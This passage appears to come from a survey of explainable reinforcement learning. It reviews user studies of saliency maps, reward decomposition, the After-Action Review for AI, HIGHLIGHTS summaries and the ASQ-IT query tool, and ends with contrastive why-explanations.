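| None | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.90 | |
| Pedestrian | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 3.28 |
| Parked car | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.065 |

The pedestrian would be bright on the map and the parked car almost invisible. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so a blur that raised both scores by 1 would leave the policy unchanged, but the formula would still give the patch a saliency of 1. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

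Perturbation-based saliency maps have many variants. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares blurring, blacking out patches, random masks and SARFA, a scoring method that works with different kinds of perturbation.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on an agent with a planted flaw. They trained one Breakout agent on frames with extra pixels at the top that showed an expert's next move, and a second agent on frames where those pixels were random. The two agents seemed to play almost identically. Of 31 students who watched plain videos of them, 11 correctly chose the second agent as more robust, and 18 did after watching the same videos with saliency maps. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second viewing. The flaw also suited the method unusually well, because students only had to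 notice that the agent was responding to the wrong part of the screen.

### Splitting an action value by type of reward

A saliency map shows which parts of the input affect the agent, but not what the agent expects to gain. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, address that question by sorting the rewards into types that people can recognise. The agent learns a separate action value for each type, and these add up to the ordinary action value:

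Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + …

Suppose that a tank in a strategy game can attack a small enemy fort or a big one, and that its designers distinguish three types of reward:

| Type of reward | Attack small fort | Attack big fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemies | 25 | 60 | −35 |
| Destroying enemies | 90 | 40 | +50 |
| Harming friends | −20 | −30 | +10 |
| Action value | 95 | 70 | +25 |

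The agent attacks the small fort. The totals show only that it prefers this option by 25 points, but the last column shows that it gives up some damage to the enemy for a better chance of destroying something. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such a comparison to a minimum sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here, the 50 points for destroying enemies are enough because they outweigh the 35 points lost on damage. The agent would have made the same choice without the 10 points for harming friends less.

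### Four groups watch the same agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars in an experiment first reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and described more fully in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and must attack the object in one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harming friends. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. Every participant could consider the same decisions because the agent had only four possible actions. StarCraft II offers about 10²⁶ at any moment, so people watching it notice different things.

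The agent learned separate values for six types of reward: damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A chart showed one bar for each combination of reward type and action, 24 in all. To make the saliency maps, the researchers altered objects instead of blurring pixels. They turned friends into enemies, turned big forts into small ones, turned cities into forts, removed tanks, and raised or lowered an object's health by 30%. Each bar had five maps, one for each kind of change. An object's brightness on a map showed how much changing it in that way moved the bar's value.

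The study recruited 124 participants from the university. None was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course, though 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. After a 20-minute tutorial, everyone worked through 14 of the agent's decisions. For each one, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason, and then saw its action and any display their group received. They therefore had to predict each decision from what they had learned about earlier ones.

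Each prediction scored one point if correct and zero otherwise. To score mental models, the researchers asked participants at the end to describe how the agent worked. They gave 25% for each of four ideas: the agent behaves consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for subtler ideas and subtracted a little for misconceptions.

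People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published analysis implies a gap of about 23 percentage points. Neither display alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars did better than those who did not (p = 0.012), but the equivalent difference for saliency maps was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.086).

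The descriptions suggest what people learned from each display:

| Point made about the agent | Participants who made it | How many had seen the display |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises its score | 46 | 36 had seen reward bars |
| It considers future rewards | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| It is too afraid of harming friends | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
| It changes its behaviour when close to death | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

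About half of all participants saw each display, so 9 out of 13 and 10 out of 15 are weak evidence. The figure of 36 out of 46 is more striking, but participants earned a quarter of the marks for writing that the agent maximises its score. They could have picked up that idea from the label on the chart, because the tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score.

The exaggerated fear of harming friends is better evidence, because it was a real flaw that the researchers had not planted. The agent learned through SARSA, an algorithm that updates the value for each reward type c after every action:

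Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the update, r_c is the reward the agent just received, and a′ is the action it takes in the next state s′. During training, some of those next actions are random so that the agent tries new things. Suppose that 10% are random, half of the quadrants contain friends, and attacking a friend costs 100 points. The agent loses an average of 5 points per step to random attacks. With γ = 0.9 and a game that never ends, these future losses add up to 5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 points, which the agent would expect to lose through harming friends even if it was now attacking an enemy.

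The random actions stop after training, but the learned values remain. The warning sign in the chart therefore correctly showed what the agent had learned, but not what would happen in the game. A developer could use it to find the problem in the training algorithm, while an end user might wrongly conclude that the tank was about to attack its allies.

### When two displays were worse than none

The participants also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental effort. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only maps. People who saw both displays felt more pressed for time than the researchers expected from adding the separate demands of the maps, the bars and the game.

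People with both displays had more to read and had to work out which parts mattered. They had four rows of saliency maps as well as the 24 bars, while the group with maps alone had one row. At the sixth decision, one participant with both displays tried to combine the agent's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, and predicted the wrong target. A participant with no explanation correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. At the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, the group with both displays had the lowest accuracy and the group with neither had the highest.

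Overload is a plausible explanation for those three results, but they are weak evidence of it. If the displays made no difference, we would expect each of the four groups to come last at three or four of the 14 decisions. Every group, including the one with no explanation, came first several times. The displays with maps also differed in how many they showed (one row or four), so the number of maps may have caused the trouble, not the combination of maps and bars.

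At other decisions the bars seemed to help. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy on the map, which surprised people who expected it to protect its friends. At all three decisions involving enemy tanks, the two groups with reward bars predicted better than the two groups without them. None of the six reward types was for damaging a tank, so people who thought in terms of the bars had less reason to expect the agent to attack one.

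Reward bars also drew attention away from the game. Many participants tried to predict the agent's action by imagining the chart that would accompany it. The group with only reward bars referred to the current state of the game significantly less often than any other group. When people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars imagined the next explanation, 91% of their answers mentioned only the bars, so they may have made little use of the maps.

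Overall, the displays did not measurably improve prediction. This may be because right-or-wrong scoring treats a near miss the same as a large error. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) therefore reanalysed the data with partial credit in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*. At the first decision, the agent valued its four options at 31, −28, −284 and −313 points. A participant who chose the second option was 59 points out, and one who chose the third was 315 points out. The four groups did not differ significantly on this scale (p = 0.87) or when the researchers scored each choice by its position in the agent's ranking (p = 0.59).

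Koujalgi and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which 86 people predicted an agent's moves in a four-in-a-row game. The participants saw up to three charts of how the agent scored each square. The only significant result came from the first of four predictions, where one group with two charts did worse than the rest. In the agent's ranking of possible moves, this group's choices averaged 15.4 places below the agent's choice, compared with 10.6 for people with no charts. But people with all three charts averaged 6.8, so the number of charts alone cannot explain the result.

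*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also found no overall benefit from saliency maps in an earlier experiment with a Pac-Man agent. People predicted the agent's behavior equally well from maps of the important objects and from ordinary screenshots, although the results varied greatly between situations.

### Testing what a saliency map seems to show

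These experiments test whether people can use saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues asked whether the conclusions researchers draw from the maps are true. They looked at 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about an agent, 46 claims in total. All 46 treated bright areas as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested at all. One was that an agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could show that a network had "misunderstood" something.

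Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every such claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They watched agents play, wrote three claims of their own in this form, and tested them by changing the game in ToyBox, a set of Atari games whose contents researchers can edit. Moving an enemy in ToyBox produces an image that could appear in the game, whereas masking creates unnatural images.

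The first claim, a popular one, was that Breakout agents aim at tunnels through the wall. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall and also slid it sideways by different amounts. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, so its saliency depended heavily on its position.

The second claim was that an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, might be using the on-screen score to remember its route, because the score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero now and then, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, usually because it died early. But the score's saliency changed only slightly, and these small shifts in saliency had little correlation with the lost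 reward. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or which changes would do the most harm.

The third claim was that enemies became more salient as they approached because the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. The pattern had looked obvious to the people watching, but the researchers measured 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

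The tests supported none of the three explanations, though they did support the narrower finding that the Amidar agent depended on the displayed score. They covered two games and one type of agent, and the three explanations were not among the 46 claims in the survey, so we cannot tell how many of the surveyed claims are false. The tests also do not rule out the behaviour itself, since an agent could avoid nearby enemies even if their brightness on a saliency map did not track their distance. Atrey and colleagues conclude that developers should use saliency maps to explore ideas about an agent, not to explain it.

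Greydanus and colleagues' work on Ms. Pac-Man shows how saliency maps can help with debugging. Their agent kept running into ghosts, and the maps suggested that it was not tracking them, so the researchers checked the reward function and found that the agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. Anyone can check the reward function, and it would still be a likely cause of the problem if the map were misleading. A developer could test the idea by moving a ghost into the agent's path to see whether its action changes, then adding a penalty and retraining it. Greydanus and colleagues did not report doing either. The StarCraft developer in Wu and colleagues' interviews did act on a map, and the agent's improvement was stronger evidence than the map.

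### From displays to a procedure

The Oregon State group next considered how people were supposed to use an explanation. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) suggest that people who receive only an explanation have to understand the agent and invent a way of investigating it at the same time. The group chose an existing method, the After-Action Review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. Hospitals and fire services have since adopted it.

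Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted the review for one person assessing an agent with the help of a facilitator. They called it After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | The facilitator explains the situation and how the assessment will work. |
| 2. Explain the objectives | The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve. |
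| 3. Review what should happen | The assessor says what the agent should do next. |
| 4. Identify what happened | The assessor watches the agent and describes what it did. |
| 5. Examine why | The assessor suggests reasons, then studies the agent's explanation. |
| 6. Formalise learning | The assessor decides whether to let the agent make such decisions, and what to change. |
| 7. Review the whole session | The assessor considers what went well and what did not. |

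The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision or group of decisions. They commit to an expectation before seeing the result, which makes a surprise harder to explain away. In step 6, they answer a direct question about appropriate trust in a particular kind of decision, rather than in the agent as a whole.

Mai and colleagues tried the procedure with 11 students who knew strategy games but had not studied AI. The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II in which two sides buy troops that march towards each other along two lanes. The agent chose its moves by predicting how the next two rounds might go, and the explanation was a diagram of those predictions. Most students said that the questions kept their thinking organised. But even with the questions, several were confident that the agent was following a long-term plan, which a diagram covering two rounds could not show.

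Dodge, Khanna and colleagues later found that people could use the procedure with this kind of diagram to show that some of the agent's predictions were false. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021) investigated how to scale up the procedure for more complex agents. Neither project compared people who used the procedure with people who did not.

Khanna and colleagues made that comparison with 65 experienced players of strategy games who had never taken an AI class. They assigned 33 to the procedure and 32 to a control group by coin toss. Everyone watched the same agent lose the same game and looked for problems in the same diagrams at two points in the game, spending 10 to 40 minutes on each point. The diagrams contained ten bugs that arose naturally in the agent, some of which the researchers had exaggerated to make them easier to notice. Five were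 errors in predicting the next state, such as two soldiers emerging from a building that can produce only one per round. The other five were errors in judging who would win. In one, the agent's estimated chance of winning fell from over 99% to 0.1% after a trivial change to its move.

The control group described what the agent had done at each point and then searched the diagram in any order. The procedure group also had to say why the agent had done it and what they would change. They answered these questions for each problem they found, which they could also label, and they had to finish one row of the diagram before starting the next.

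| Average per participant | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a bug (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant, though the difference in precision only narrowly (p = 0.046). Reporting more problems usually means raising more false alarms, so an increase in both recall and precision is a good result. Khanna and colleagues write that people who used the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any given bug, but that figure is an average odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. The procedure group's recall was nearly three times as high as the other group's. They still missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, and over 80% of their reports were wrong.

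The procedure group also spent significantly longer on the task, and the extra time alone might have helped them find more bugs. The experiment cannot separate the effect of time from the effects of the questions, the labels or the fixed order of work. Participants whose labels described game or AI concepts tended to find more bugs, but they may already have understood the diagrams better. The questionnaire showed no significant increase in mental load, though 14 of the 65 participants did not complete it.

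The choice of bugs limits how far the result applies to developers. The researchers looked for objective errors, often violations of the game's rules, so a careful player could find them by checking the diagram for contradictions. A badly chosen discount factor or reward function might not create a contradiction, because the agent could predict the next two rounds perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal.

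### Training, presentation or content

A defender of saliency maps and reward bars could argue that the displays were sound but that people had too little training or saw them in a poor layout. The Anderson experiment partly supports this. Participants had a 20-minute tutorial and at most eight minutes for most decisions. The reward bars were some distance from the game map, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that people spent too long looking at the bars. They suggest letting users call up explanations on demand, since at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly on each of four of the 14 decisions. Khanna and colleagues' experiment supports the argument more strongly, because both groups had the same diagrams and the control group must therefore have missed information in them.

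However, practice alone does not seem to be enough. Participants in the Anderson experiment showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions, even though they saw the right answer each time. Khanna and colleagues gave people a 30-to-40-minute tutorial and a structured procedure, but participants still missed most of the bugs.

For saliency maps, the reply also has to account for Atrey and colleagues' results. The researchers who made the 46 claims understood how the maps worked, but still drew conclusions that the maps could not support. In Amidar, the maps looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly. Better training could teach people not to guess why a patch is bright, but it could not help them find reasons that the map does not contain.

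Better training and design are more likely to help with reward bars, because the bars contain information about the agent's reasons. Eight people with no background in AI used them to discover a flaw in how the agent had learned. A clearer layout, or a minimum sufficient explanation in place of 24 bars, might help more people do the same. None of these experiments varied the training or the layout while keeping the content fixed, so they cannot show how much either would help.

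## ASQ-IT: video clips chosen by the user's own query

Saliency maps and reward bars explain one decision at a time. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent also needs to know how it behaves across many situations. Watching the agent can show this, but a driving agent can produce thousands of hours of recordings, most of them uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018) point out that people reviewing long recordings may give up early or stop paying attention, and so miss important moments. Their method, HIGHLIGHTS, selects a few clips automatically. A later tool, ASQ-IT, lets users describe the clips they want to see.

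### How HIGHLIGHTS selects clips

The gap that HIGHLIGHTS looks for, between a state's best and worst action values, measures how much the choice matters:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose a driving agent passes through three situations on one journey:

| Situation | Best action value | Worst action value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50 (stay in lane) | 48 (change lane) | 2 |
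| Approaching its exit | 50 (take the exit) | 20 (drive past) | 30 |
| Closing on a stopped lorry | 40 (brake) | −60 (keep speed) | 100 |

With room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS would show the lorry and the exit. It keeps a shortlist of clips while the agent runs in simulation, and replaces the least important one whenever it finds a more important state. Each clip includes the states just before and after the important one. In their experiments, Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man.

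The most important states in a game may all look alike, so the viewer could see five clips of narrow escapes from ghosts. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one on the shortlist and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. This leaves room for less important but different situations.

Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. People watched clips of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, 40 people picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early. In a second experiment with 48 participants, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved people's choices between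 the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart.

People's confidence did not always match their accuracy. When the first group compared the middle agent with the best one, HIGHLIGHTS led to better choices than random clips did, but people felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

A HIGHLIGHTS summary may leave out a danger the agent has failed to learn, because the importance score comes from the agent's own action values. Suppose the agent has never learned to avoid stopped lorries and, when approaching one, assigns a value of 41 to keeping its speed and 40 to braking. The importance of that state would be 1, and HIGHLIGHTS would omit the clip that showed the agent's worst fault. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poorly trained agents may not recognise the states that people consider important.

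### Why users might want to choose

A fixed selection may also miss the situation a particular user cares about. A passenger who wants to know how the car changes lanes in heavy traffic learns little from five clips of emergency stops. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) see automatic summaries as a good starting point because they save users from writing many queries. They also argue that users should be able to ask about other situations in their own language.

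Agents may also be hard to compare from their HIGHLIGHTS clips. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) note that two agents may act alike in their most important states even if one is much better overall, so their clips could look much the same.

A fixed selection is also a poor way to test an idea. Suppose a viewer suspects that the car loses control when it is in lane 2 beside another car. To check this, the viewer needs to see the car in that situation, alone in lane 2, and beside another car while in a different lane. HIGHLIGHTS would include all three only by luck.

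Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) designed ASQ-IT for this kind of investigation. They argue that most explanation methods answer questions chosen by researchers, whereas social science research suggests that a good explanation works more like a conversation. With ASQ-IT, the user submits a query, watches the matching clips and then refines the query.

### From menus to a formula

In pilot studies, Amitai and colleagues first let people type whatever they wanted to see. Participants watching an agent play Frogger wrote requests such as "The Frog can jump longer", which were too vague for a program to search for. The researchers then tried a written template and finally settled on drop-down menus.

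In the tested version of ASQ-IT, the agent drives a green car among blue cars on a four-lane road seen from above, with lane 1 at the top. Menus let the user choose the green car's lane and its position relative to other cars at the start and end of the clip. Another menu sets a constraint on what happens in between. The menus allow 30,000 different queries.

Each menu item is a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of a single frame. Someone who knows the domain writes a short function for each one. For example, "lane 1" is true if the green car's vertical position falls within a certain range, and "behind" is true if a blue car is ahead in the same lane. ASQ-IT applies these functions to every frame in a library of recorded drives and lists the predicates that are true of each frame. The tool needs only these recordings, not access to the agent's network or reward function.

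ASQ-IT then translates the user's choices into linear temporal logic over finite sequences, or LTLf. This is a formal language for describing how things change over a sequence that has an end. It combines the usual symbols for "and" (∧) and "not" (¬) with operators for time:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true in the next frame |
| F p | p is true now or in some later frame |
| G p | p is true in this frame and all later ones |
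| p U q | p stays true until q is true |

Such formulas are easy to get wrong. In one of their own examples, Amitai and colleagues mix up a clip that satisfies "always lane 1" with one that does not. The menus save users from writing the formulas themselves.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose a user wants to see how the car gets out from behind slow traffic and crosses the road. The user chooses "lane 1" and "behind" for the start, "lane 4" for the end, and the constraint that "behind" changes along the way. ASQ-IT turns this into:

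(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ FG lane-4

The first part describes the opening frame. The second requires at least one frame with no car ahead. The third requires the car to stay in lane 4 from some frame onwards, so the clip must end with the car in that lane.

To search the library, ASQ-IT converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of stages as it reads each frame. Here is how it might process a recorded drive, shortened to seven frames:

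| Frame | Lane | Behind a car? | Stage after reading the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | Waiting for lane 1 with a car ahead |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | Waiting for a frame with no car ahead |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Waiting for a frame with no car ahead |
| 4 | 2 | No | Waiting for lane 4 |
| 5 | 3 | No | Waiting for lane 4 |
| 6 | 4 | Yes | Match found |
| 7 | 4 | Yes | New search: waiting for lane 1 with a car ahead |

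The match shows that a suitable clip ends at frame 6. To find where it begins, ASQ-IT runs a reversed automaton backwards from frame 6. It stops at frame 3, the nearest frame in which the car is in lane 1 behind another car. The user sees frames 3 to 6, and the search continues from frame 7.

If the user changed the constraint to "behind" staying constant, the formula would become:

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

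This drive would no longer match, because there is no car ahead in frames 4 and 5.

Real clips are longer than four frames. ASQ-IT sets a minimum and maximum length, because a very long clip could match the requested start and end but contain a lot of unrelated driving. The search reads each recording at most twice and took an average of 0.19 seconds over ten test queries. Building the automaton took 1.16 seconds. In the user study described below, people saw up to four randomly chosen matches at a time and could load more.

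### Whether laypeople understood the queries

Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 laypeople online and excluded two who finished unusually quickly. After about ten minutes of training and some time to explore the tool, participants answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. In two questions, they watched a clip and chose the query that could have produced it. In another two, they read a description and chose the matching query, and in the last two, they read a query and chose the matching description.

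On each of the six questions, participants did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing, and on four of them, about 90% answered correctly. Nearly all the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from misunderstanding or ignoring the constraints.

Most participants could read a query and recognise the right one among four. Turning their own question into menu choices is harder, and the scored questions did not test this.

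Participants generally rated the tool effective but were neutral about its efficiency. They asked for fewer options but also wanted to specify the car's speed and its distance from other cars. These requests are hard to reconcile because each new kind of question needs another menu item.

### Finding what makes an agent go wrong

The second study tested whether ASQ-IT could help people find a fault. The participants were thirteen graduate students who had each completed at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which offered 40 clips in order of importance. A researcher sat with each participant and encouraged them to think aloud.

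The researchers made each faulty agent by joining two policies. The first drove normally until a trigger occurred, and then the second took over. In the opening task, the second policy favoured the top lane, and participants had to pick the trigger from four options. All eight participants using ASQ-IT found it by querying the options, and six recognised it as soon as they saw the clips. Participants using HIGHLIGHTS had to wait for the options to appear and mainly chose the one they had seen most often.

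In the main task, the second policy tried to hit other cars. It took over when the green car was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. The researchers told participants what the fault was, showed them two clips of it and asked them to suggest triggers. Participants then tested their ideas with their assigned tool and gave one final answer.

An exact answer earned 3 points, and an exact answer among several suggestions earned 2. A partly correct answer, such as one of the two conditions, earned 1 point, according to an earlier version of the paper (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023).

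| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested the exact trigger at first | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score before testing their ideas | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after testing | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

One ASQ-IT user, A3, suspected that the trigger was being above another car, either in any lane or only in lane 2. A3 first searched for clips that began with the car in lane 2 above another car, and remarked that "it looks like it's starting to lose control". A3 then removed the lane from the query, but most of the clips still showed lane 2, so A3 specified other lanes. Finally, A3 tested whether being in lane 2 was enough by itself and quickly rejected the idea. By varying the two conditions separately, A3 reached the right answer and became slightly more confident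 in it.

Another user, A7, first thought, wrongly, that the car was speeding up to catch the cars ahead. After nine queries and 72 clips, A7 found the exact trigger. But more queries did not always help. One participant made eight and ended with the same partly correct answer they started with. Another became more confident in a partly correct answer, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias.

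People who used HIGHLIGHTS found it hard to rule out possible explanations. Three of the four who had suggested the exact trigger abandoned it for a broader answer that was only partly right. One of them, H5, watched 108 clips, which must have included many repeats. H5 complained that seeing the same behaviour again was no help "because I need to refute". HIGHLIGHTS also tended to show the moments around a crash and sometimes left out the earlier trigger.

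### How much the comparison shows

Only five of the 13 participants identified the trigger, too few to show that ASQ-IT works better. If the same five would have succeeded with either tool, chance alone would put at least four of them in the ASQ-IT group about 32% of the time.

The change in average scores is also hard to interpret. The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better suggestions, so it had less room to improve. Nobody could score 2 for a final answer, so anyone who had earlier scored 2 by listing the exact trigger among several ideas had to move up to 3 or drop to 1 or 0.

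The planted fault suited ASQ-IT well because its trigger consisted of two items from the tool's menus. A patient user could have tried all 25 combinations of starting lane and position. A real fault might depend on speed or distance, which the menus did not cover, and might occur intermittently, without a clear trigger.

HIGHLIGHTS was also a weak baseline for this task because it selects high-stakes decisions, not situations that cause an agent to change its behaviour. A third group with random clips would have shown whether HIGHLIGHTS made people do worse than random clips would.

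One researcher, who had helped design ASQ-IT, interviewed all the participants. Amitai and colleagues argue that any influence from the interviewer applied equally to both groups. But an interviewer may unintentionally encourage people more when they are using the interviewer's own tool. This could have affected the satisfaction ratings, which were higher for ASQ-IT.

The sessions are better evidence of how people used the tools than of how often they succeeded. A3 could look for clips that might disprove an idea, while H5 knew what kind of clip was needed but couldn't request it. This supports letting users choose clips when they have an idea to test. Amitai and colleagues accept that a fixed summary may be better for someone who only wants a general impression, since writing queries takes effort.

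### What users still cannot ask

Users can only build queries from the words that designers provide. Three of the eight ASQ-IT users suggested triggers that involved speed, changing lanes or the agent regretting an earlier action. The menus had no item for speed, and nobody could write a simple function to detect regret. The available words can also be too coarse. As the researchers describe it, "behind" applies whenever a car is ahead in the same lane, whether the gap is five metres or fifty.

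With a language model, users could type questions instead of using the menus. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, used GPT-4.1 to match typed questions about single decisions to explanation tools, with 96.7% accuracy. Typed questions would be easier to write, but Amitai and colleagues warn that users would lose the menus' guidance. A language model might also write missing functions, such as one that detects when the car is speeding, but users would need a way to check that the function measured the right thing.

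ASQ-IT is also limited to searching existing recordings of the agent, whereas LangXRL lets users edit what the agent observed and see how its decision changes. Participants in the first study wanted to see the car respond to obstacles and emergency vehicles. A designer could add "emergency vehicle" to the menu, but the search would find nothing unless the simulated traffic had included one.

A search with no results is difficult to interpret, because the agent may avoid the situation or the situation may be too rare to appear in the library. If a situation arises in one drive in 1,000 and the library contains 300 drives, there is a 74% chance that the library has no examples of it.

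Clips that match a query can also mislead. In the opening task, A3 asked for clips that ended in lane 1, to see whether the agent could get there or would crash on the way. The researcher had to explain that ASQ-IT shows only clips that satisfy the whole query, so the agent would always appear to succeed. A user who wants to see failures has to leave the ending blank.

A count beside the clips would show users whether they were watching the agent's usual behaviour or an exception. For example, users might see that the car reached lane 4 in 6 of the 80 drives that began the same way. This would be similar to the behaviour measures that Rachum and colleagues propose.

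Users also need to suspect something before they can ask about it. In the study, the researchers either listed the possible triggers or described the fault and showed examples, so nobody had to discover an unknown problem. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overview and then investigating with ASQ-IT, but they did not test this combination. HIGHLIGHTS could still miss any danger the agent had failed to learn. Adding random clips would give users a chance to notice it. A3 suggested watching random clips to learn what normal driving looked like.

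A written summary could also give users ideas about what to ask. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) converts records of an agent's behaviour into sentences and uses a language model to summarise the patterns. In a study of 192 people, about three-quarters preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, but the summaries did not significantly improve participants' ability to recognise which agent was being described.

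Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions. But the language model had received only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, with no access to its policy, so any reasons it gave were guesses based on the agent's behaviour. Developers had complained to Wu and colleagues about similar explanations from human commentary. A user could check a pattern described in the language model's summary by searching for clips that contradict it, but the clips would not show why the agent behaved that way.

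## Answering why and why not with causes and consequences

Other researchers have built tools that answer "why?" and "why not?" directly, by comparing what an agent did with something it could have done.

### What a "why" question leaves out

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, point out that Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, when the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them at all.

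Philosophers call the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil". In an example from *Explainable AI* (Miller and colleagues, 2017), someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window. "Because he was hot" is no help if the foil is turning on the air conditioner, since being hot is a reason to do either. But the contrast also makes explaining easier, because the answer only has to cover what differs between fact and foil.

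For a reinforcement learning agent, the fact and the foil often differ in their future consequences. In the earlier braking example, the car earns points for progress whether it brakes or keeps its speed, so progress cannot explain why it braked. The 5% risk of hitting the pedestrian can explain the braking because it exists only if the car keeps its speed. A good answer therefore needs the right foil and the consequences that distinguish it from the fact.

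*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) also considers questions that compare two real events, such as "Why did the car brake here but not at the last crossing?" A developer could investigate that question with recordings of both events, but explaining why the car braked rather than kept its speed requires estimating something that never happened. A why-question may also involve no contrast. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reports the view that people who ask out of curiosity want the whole chain of causes, while people who ask because something surprised them want a contrast.

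Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people work out the unstated foil in a "why" question, meaning the alternative the questioner has in mind. They gave 200 participants 15 short stories. One group also read a "why" question about what happened next and chose what the questioner meant. The other three groups judged what would happen next, which alternative was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for expectations beforehand. The foil therefore depends on what the questioner finds surprising afterwards, and a tool cannot learn that from the agent's own data. It can avoid guessing by letting users name the foil.

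### From an action to its rewards

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) let users choose "why" or "why not" and then select an action. The answer comes from an action influence model, a graph of how the agent's actions change the game it plays. Each node is a quantity in the game, and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another when the agent takes a particular action.

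Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine quantities. Two of the actions are building supply depots, which allow a larger army, and building barracks, which produce troops:

| Action | Chain of effects |
|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | More supply depots → more troops → more enemy units and buildings destroyed |
| Build a barracks | More barracks → more troops → more enemy units and buildings destroyed |

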